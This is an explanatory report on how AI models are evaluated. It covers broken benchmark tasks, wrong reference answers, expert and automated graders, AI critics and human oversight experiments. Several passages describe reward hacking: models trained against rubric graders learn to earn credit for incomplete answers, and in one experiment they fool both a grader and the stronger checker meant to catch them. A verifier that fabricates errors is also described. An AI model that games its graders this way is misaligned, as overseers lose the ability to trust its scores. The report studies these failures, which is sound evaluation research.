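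OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment; this review flagged 200 as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

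The two reviews reached different verdicts on at least 49 tasks. They weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Highest score if every flawed task fails | 83.6% | 72.6% or 65.9% |
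| Best score reported | 80.9% | 80.3% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score was well above the apparent limit, so that model must have passed at least 105 of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. Some of these passes can be explained by tests that were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes, but the engineers gave this as the main flaw in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. For the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered hidden requirements, or the engineers were wrong to call the tasks broken. Removing the flawed tasks from the total is therefore not enough to show how good a model is.

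The audit of SWE-bench Verified could easily have missed lenient tests, because it covered only problems o3 had trouble passing. People have little reason to look closely at a problem a model appears to have solved.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Reference answers can be wrong even when they are short and factual. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes each question as having a known, unambiguous answer.

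FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with a team of experts. Its online post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The exam's makers then checked a health-focused subset, where experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. The estimated error rate therefore depends a lot on how researchers settle disagreements between experts.

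The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts in the original review spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check whether the answer was right. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of questions that it vetted itself.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They found 668 questions sound as released, revised another 1,143, and could not settle whether the remaining 689 were valid.

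Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that came with an answer, so fewer than 1,143 wrong answers were corrected. The models' scores give a better idea of how many changes mattered. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 percentage points overall, and by 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only exam (9.95 ÷ 38.04 = 0.26). The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for two more. Some of the changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower.

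Some corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. The revised answer is always, as the theory implies, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

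Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models they tested. They used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions, which may have brought the corrected answers closer to those that models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions.

The limits of expert judgment are clearest in the 689 unsettled questions, where reviewers couldn't tell whether the questions and answers were valid even with help from colleagues and leading models. Some questions depended on unusual assumptions, some needed knowledge the reviewers didn't have, and on others the experts disagreed. Unsettled questions were most common in engineering and the humanities, where reviewers were unsure about roughly three-quarters of the answers that had not passed the first check.

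Wrong reference answers can also make a model look overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Before the corrections, it had often given confident answers that were wrongly marked incorrect.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. A smaller set gives reviewers more time for each question, but SWE-bench Verified was also a smaller, refined set, and only a later audit showed how many flaws remained.

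These errors matter more as scores rise, because better models get more of the sound questions right but still lose points on the faulty ones. The best score in the exam's original paper was 8%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the text-only questions, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for a model that could use tools. The table shows the effect if 18% of the reference answers were wrong and models always lost points on those questions.

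| Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of these caused by wrong reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 20% |
| 55.5% | 44.5% | 40% |
| 74.2% | 25.8% | 70% |

At a score of 8%, a developer could safely assume that most of the failures were the model's mistakes, but at 74.2% most of them would be due to errors in the exam. A score above 82% would be suspicious, because the model would have to be giving some of the same wrong answers as the answer key.

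### Where experts still judge well

Experts can still tell good work from bad in many areas. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, each drawn from a real case. A question might involve a German personnel decision that requires consulting the works council, which represents employees. Six leading models answered each question, and two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. Each expert took about five hours to grade one question's six answers, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

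The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning, checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranked all the answers by preference. An answer counted as solving the question if its scores averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the requirements. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. Mistral Large came last with 18.4%.

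Two experts often ranked the same answers differently. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of answers they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, was 0.34. So they agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs, close to the 71% agreement in GDPval. They agreed somewhat more when they used the list of requirements, with a tau of 0.43.

The overall results were much more stable than these individual judgments. About 150 questions would have been enough to rank the models with high confidence. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in almost the same order, though the harshest group could barely separate the top two. A developer comparing models can therefore rely on experts who often disagree, as long as there are enough of them, but a stable overall ranking doesn't help a company decide whether to follow a particular answer.

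Arnal and colleagues also compared the models with experts who had written the questions. For 33 questions, these experts wrote ideal answers, which other experts graded blindly. The ideal answers solved 92.4% of the questions and beat all six models in 74% of the rankings.

The comparison favours the human experts in several ways. They wrote the requirements for their own questions, so it is unsurprising that their answers met 94.9% of them. In ClinConsensus, physicians answering cases written by other people met only about a third of the criteria. EuroExec also required that each question or its requirements be rewritten, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements. It had no similar filter to remove questions that people found easy. The models also had no tools or access to files.

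These choices probably explain much of the difference from GDPval, where graders rated GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. GDPval used detailed instructions and gave models reference files and software tools. Neither result shows how models compare with professionals in general, but EuroExec shows that experts can still find serious faults in the best models' work when the questions draw on cases they know first-hand.

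First-hand knowledge of a task also helps experts judge research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, and it worked, but the researchers who had done the original work still rejected both results. They were unusually well placed to judge because they had worked on the same questions, though they may have been biased towards their own approach. Two questions are also too few to estimate how often agents fail.

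### Reference answers that come from the case itself

Expert opinion is a poor standard for judging a model that may be more accurate than the experts. In medicine, a model's diagnosis can sometimes be checked instead against later tests or the course of the illness, which can reveal what the patient had.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

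The reference answers were the established diagnoses of the cases, so the physicians in the comparison did not decide who was right. If one of those physicians, with an accuracy of 36%, had provided the reference answers for the hard cases, the physician would have scored 100% and MAI-DxO at most 53%. The two could agree on a correct diagnosis in at most 36% of cases, and on a wrong one in at most the 17% of cases that MAI-DxO gets wrong.

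An established diagnosis is still a human judgment, but the doctors who made it had evidence that nobody had at the start of the case. The study also compared MAI-DxO with generalists, but a real patient with a puzzling illness would probably see specialists.

Most of the work in GDPval and EuroExec has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis. A company that follows a marketing plan doesn't find out how a different one would have worked, so even years later it may have to rely on experts' opinions about which was better.

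## Can an automated grader stand in for the experts?

A model can grade in seconds what took EuroExec's experts hours, so developers would like automated graders to do most of the grading. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated evaluation, reports that such graders now compare models, supply rewards and filter training data. To replace experts, a grader has to match their verdicts, even when the answers come from a stronger model or one trained to score well with that grader.

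### Building a grader from expert labels

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds graders with experts' help, made one for news reporting. Senior experts, including former intelligence directors, looked at AI-written answers and explained in interviews what was good or bad about them. Discussing real answers brings out things experts notice but might not mention if asked for general principles. A small team turned the recurring reasons into written standards. For example, one standard sorts cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Another flags state-controlled outlets such as RT, but not the BBC, because it is editorially independent.

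Other experts then applied the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements to produce the reference labels. When experts kept disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrote it. After that, the standards stayed fixed and the team adjusted only the grader, until it matched the labels about as well as the experts matched each other or stopped improving. Some graders need one call to a model, while others need several and use ordinary code to add up the scores.

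Forum AI wrote instructions for existing models. Developers can also train a model on examples of judging. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that this approach is often preferred because it gets better results from smaller models and makes them less prone to common biases.

Either way, the final test must use answers that were not used to build the grader. Repeatedly adjusting a grader can fit it to the quirks of one set of labels, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Forum AI held back about 150 cited sources and 160 answers for this test. The two experts who labelled the sources had not helped write the standards.

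### What the agreement scores mean

Forum AI measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts each flag 6 of 100 sources as state-controlled, and 4 sources are flagged by both. They disagree on 4 sources, so their verdicts match 96% of the time. But if each had flagged 6 sources at random, they would have disagreed on about 11, so alpha is only about 0.65, just below Forum AI's minimum of 0.67.

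It compared the grader with the experts' settled labels using F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the experts' flags that the grader also caught. If experts flag 20 sources and the grader flags 25, including 18 of those 20, its precision is 72%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 0.80.

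| What the label records | Alpha between two experts | F1 of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Politically neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns are on different scales, so the table doesn't show that the grader beats the experts at spotting state-controlled outlets. F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, and these figures give more weight to common categories. In the example with 6 state-controlled sources in 100, a grader that never flagged anything would get a weighted F1 of 0.91, but below 0.5 if both categories had equal weight. Forum AI's grader still scores 0.95 with equal weights, so it does find the rare cases. It did less well at ranking whole answers by the overall quality of their sources, where its correlation with the experts' ranking was only 0.37.

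Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build graders from a short description and some unlabelled examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert-based grader scored 0.79 at detecting bad sources, while the agents' graders scored 0.30 and 0.03. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. But the agents didn't have the experts' definition of a bad source, which included specific things such as commercial content and outlets writing outside their field. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing instructions rather than missing expertise. Giving an agent the written standards but no labels would have been a fairer test.

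All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which benefits if customers believe that prompting a model themselves is not enough. The company keeps its test sets private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from repeating the test. It has not yet published results for factual accuracy, which is harder to grade because the grader has to extract each claim and check it.

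### Clinical failures that graders passed

The medical benchmark *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly automated graders can do on diagnosis. Clinicians made 200 versions of 40 rare cases by removing clues step by step, and two models tried to diagnose each version. A panel of two physicians and two senior interns scored the answers. The researchers then gave four automated graders 142 answers that had scored no more than 0.25 out of 1, along with the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis.

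Even the best grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave a passing score of at least 0.75 to 47.9% of these failures. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, passed every failure for which it returned a valid score. One answer mentioned signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach in its reasoning, but its final diagnosis was a blockage in the small intestine. The experts gave it 0, while automated graders gave it full marks.

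A high F1 can hide this kind of error. Suppose a grader is given 300 good answers and 100 dangerous ones, and passes all the good ones and 48 of the dangerous ones. Its F1 for recognising good answers is 0.93, even though it misses almost half of the dangerous answers. Developers therefore need to measure separately how often a grader passes answers that experts have failed. CLExEval measured only that rate, so it doesn't show how often the graders would have rejected good answers.

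The graders in CLExEval were also weak by current standards. They were GPT-4o-mini and small models with about 8 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria, and GPT-5 4.4%. Better graders still struggle with hard cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, cites a test of 18 graders on difficult, disputed rubric criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

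In GDPval, too, the automated grader agreed with professionals less often than professionals agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues concluded from EuroExec that human evaluation is best for open-ended tasks, although they tested only one frontier model as a grader.

### How many expert labels a grader can save

An imperfect grader can still be useful if experts measure its errors. The grader marks thousands of answers, and experts mark a random sample of them. The difference between their verdicts on the sample estimates the grader's bias, which the developer subtracts from the grader's overall score. This produces an unbiased estimate of the model's true score with fewer expert labels.

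Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can save at most half of the expert labels when the grader's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers. The limit holds however many answers the grader marks. The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that experts label a random sample, that the estimate must be unbiased, and that the grader's verdicts are correct at least half of the time.

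The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's verdicts and the true ones:

**value of one expert label = at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) ordinary labels**

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, measuring its score to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 860 expert labels without a grader. Now add a grader whose verdicts are correct 90% of the time. The best possible grader with this accuracy makes all its mistakes by rejecting right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects all 100 wrong ones and 100 right ones. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which reduces the number of expert labels needed to about 480. A grader that makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers reduces it only to about 530. A grader that approves everything is also 90% accurate, but it does not reduce the number at all.

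Good models are hard to grade because they make few mistakes. In this example, the grader makes as many mistakes as the model, so when they disagree, someone has to work out which is wrong.

Relying on the grader alone can even reverse a ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them are right whenever the grader is. The better models are also right on more of the questions the grader gets wrong. The grader marks those correct answers as mistakes, so the best model comes last.

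In experiments with models available in 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that graders rarely saved as many expert labels as the theoretical limit allows. The possible saving exceeded half only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The limit also applies to human raters, so if a junior doctor is less accurate than the model being graded, the doctor's labels can reduce the number needed from a more reliable panel by at most half.

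The limit rises if grading is easier than answering, because the grader can then be more accurate than the model. In the version of the theorem that allows for this, a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Choosing the sample more cleverly can also help a little. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the grader's rates of correct and false approvals into the estimate, but a developer would have to know that those rates still hold for a new model. The theorem applies only to measuring a model's performance, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn from a grader's rewards.

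### Graders that make the same mistakes

A majority vote of several automated graders, like one of human graders, does little to correct mistakes the graders share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers therefore measured how far agreement exceeded what accuracy alone would produce. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for each model's confidence.

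Across 130 open models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this. The same team found that graders favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% against 41%. In statistical tests on nine graders, this preference remained after allowing for the accuracy of the models they graded. Choosing a grader from another company is therefore not enough to make it impartial.

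*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would do so a third of the time.

Goel and colleagues found this trend in multiple-choice tests of open models, and models may make more varied mistakes in written professional work. Their evidence is also only correlational. Still, developers can't assume that a panel of leading models will catch a mistake that one of them missed.

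### How DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs

The strongest evidence that a grader can improve beyond its human labels comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. DeepSeek then trained a grader, which it calls a verifier, to list the issues in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score, with a higher reward for a closer prediction.

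This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score but support it with made-up errors. To close it, experts scored the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the verifier's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so made-up errors lowered its reward even when its score was right. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed just as accurate. But because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

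Next, DeepSeek trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's score as the main part of its reward. The model also had to assess its own proof. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned the full reward of 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the assessment accurately identified its flaws, and nothing if the assessment rated it perfect.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labels for harder proofs. At first, experts labelled each proof with the help of several AI-written analyses. DeepSeek then automated the labelling by having the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported error several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no errors, the proof received 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them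 to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels matched expert judgments well in quality checks.

Experts returned at the end to grade the finished model's best proofs. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. For the Putnam problems, it wrote many candidate proofs and revised them over up to 16 rounds, checking each candidate 64 times. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

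This shows that experts' labels can start a process that produces reliable labels for harder work. Experts still wrote the standards, labelled the first proofs and analyses, and checked the final results, but the amount they labelled did not have to grow with every round.

Proofs suit this method unusually well. One invalid step makes a proof invalid, and checking a step that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program can check it. Almost everything needed to judge a proof is on the page, whereas judging medical advice may require facts about the patient that the answer doesn't mention, and two good doctors may disagree about what to do.

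Repeated checking also works best on flaws that the verifier catches only some of the time. If each check has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier has a blind spot, it may miss the flaw every time. DeepSeek used the same model to write and check the final proofs, so the writer and checker could easily have shared blind spots. The experts' final grading was an important safeguard against this.

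### When a model trains against its grader

A grader that does well on ordinary answers can become unreliable once a model trains against it. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the rubric criteria the model had newly learned to satisfy and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

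| Training grader | Newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, rising to 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout |

The weaker grader often gave answers credit for meeting only part of a criterion, implying a point without stating it, or discussing the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far less often. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

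Even the stronger grader could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Experts did not write these rubrics, but the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including something.

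In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report medical runs in which the training grader's score rose to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31% and then fell. To reduce the problem, they removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step of training, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones. For their largest model, this raised the stronger grader's later scores by up to 2 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still fell after their peak, but more slowly. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing weaknesses in the rubrics themselves before training begins.

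Other evidence suggests that graders don't need to be very accurate to be useful. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of graders. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, cost about $0.45 to grade 1,000 medical tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $133. Models trained with Gemma scored on average one percentage point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. The researchers used Opus only to evaluate the results, not to train any of the models.

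A grader's agreement with the frontier models didn't reliably predict how well it would train other models. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but when Qwen3 8B graded a copy of itself, training made the copy worse. Plesner and colleagues don't explain why, though one possibility is that the grader and its copy miss the same errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that the choice of grader affects the trained model even when the rubric stays the same.

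These results don't rule out the problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Plesner and colleagues had frontier models score the trained models, but those graders also used rubrics. If training had taught a model to satisfy the rubrics while making its answers worse in other ways, the scores might not have shown the decline.

Checking with a stronger grader can also fail. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models were trained against graders that reason before giving a verdict. The models learned to write answers that fooled both these graders and the stronger one meant to catch exploitation. They reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A developer who compared only the two graders' scores would have missed the problem, because both were high. Finding it would have required a check that didn't depend on either grader, such as asking experts to read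 a fresh sample of the models' answers.

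## Do AI critics help people find errors they would miss?

An AI critic is a model that points out possible faults in an answer and leaves a person to judge them. It is meant to improve the expert's reading, not replace it as an automated grader does. This works only if errors are easier to confirm than to notice. For example, a tax lawyer may overlook a missed deadline but can confirm the mistake in a minute once someone points it out.

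Experts do miss errors that they could easily have confirmed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about academic papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check its citations. The others found wrong citations only by chance.

### Learning from human critiques

OpenAI built an early critic for summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries by imitating critiques written by people. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

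Raters then listed all the faults they could find in a set of summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. On summaries the model had written, they found faults in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

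People who list more faults with AI help may be accepting bad suggestions. To test for this, a separate group wrote misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers judged a similar share of the raters' critiques to be valid with and without help (71% and 73%), so the extra critiques were not mostly mistakes.

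Even with help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The critic may have helped partly because it had processed text they skipped, so an expert who reads the whole passage might gain less.

The models were also better at recognizing that a summary was flawed than at explaining why, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. This matters because a critic can help an expert only with the flaws it describes.

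### Training on planted errors

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic for computer code called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the main steps:

1. A hired programmer inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describes the bug as if reporting it in a review. The programmer also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
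2. The same programmer rates several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one mentions the bug and whether it reports problems that don't exist.
3. OpenAI trains a reward model on the programmers' overall ratings and uses it to train the critic.

Planting a bug makes critiques much easier to rate. A programmer reading a critique may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or what the critique has left out, but can easily see whether the critique mentions a bug they inserted themselves. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

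However, people may not plant the kinds of mistakes that models make. The planted bugs were more severe on average than ChatGPT's natural ones, and harder for people to catch. A critic could become good at finding planted bugs and still miss ordinary errors.

Planted errors can test a model as well as train it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for scientific work, with a case from organic chemistry. A person independently establishes the right answer, saves a verified copy, and plants a single error in another copy. The test compares the model's responses to a neutral request and to an explicit request to look for errors. Because someone must still establish the right answer, the procedure cannot test a critic on problems that no expert can solve.

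### More faults found, more faults invented

A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs but also invents more. OpenAI controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest total:

**total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized**

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer errors but contain more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a model, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each one.

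The right balance also changes as models improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of seriously flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are seriously flawed, it flags 80 flawed answers and 180 sound ones, so an expert has to check about three flagged answers to find each flawed one. If a better model produces only 10 flawed answers per 1,000, the same critic flags 8 flawed answers and 198 sound ones, and the expert has to check about 26 for each flawed one.

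CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the programmers OpenAI employed to review code, and so did ChatGPT when asked to act as a critic. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the programmers' results mainly to how short the reviews were, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing particular Python libraries. They think some people could surely beat the models.

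Other programmers started their reviews from CriticGPT's critique. They found more problems than programmers working alone and invented fewer than CriticGPT did, but they did not find more real problems than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false complaints.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the report agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and because its report may have swayed the people reading it.

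In the most often quoted result for CriticGPT, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. The abstract of McAleese and colleagues' paper says these critiques were compared with human ones, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* says they were compared with ChatGPT's. Neither comparison shows whether training on labels made with the critic's help produces a better model, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive to test.

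### Questioning the model itself

People can also look for errors by questioning the model that gave the answer. In the first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, people did this while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from academic and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and people had five minutes for each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
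|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat its best scores by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by 18 and 28 points. They described several ways of testing its claims. Some asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between so the model would not repeat itself. On the stories, they asked the model for quotations they could look up.

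The experiment was small and in some ways easier than real supervision. Bowman and colleagues report results for eight people, four for each type of question, after excluding two others who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked. Even so, they were overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

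### Where the gain came from

Participants might have done well without being good at spotting the model's errors. They could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how far this would get them. Each question had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, like the unaided participants on the exam questions. If they instead accept the answers of a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they will score:

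**0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756**

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that people achieved with the model. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the other questions as on those. For the stories, it gives 72%, compared with the actual 76.8%, so looking up quotations may have helped.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found support for this explanation in the original conversations. On exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 and 5.8), but there was no such pattern for the stories. Longer conversations did not necessarily cause the mistakes, because people probably asked more about questions they found hard. But the pattern suggests that cross-examining the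 model was not the main source of the gain.

This matters because knowledge that a person has and the model lacks becomes rarer as models improve. For someone who uses this strategy perfectly:

**gain over the deferral baseline = share of answers the person knows × model's error rate on those questions**

If a person knows the answers to 43% of the questions, the gain is about 18 percentage points when the model gets 43% of those questions wrong, 4 points when it gets 10% wrong, and 0.4 points when it gets 1% wrong. If the model knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero, even if the model makes many mistakes on other questions. Any further gain has to come from recognizing errors on questions the person could not have answered.

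### Two studies with no overall gain

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using questions whose answers most participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model was right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first on their own and then after questioning GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, much as in a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of the model's original answers.

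The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions that people answered, and people got 72 of those right. But they scored 71% overall, so they must also have missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model got right. They therefore lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

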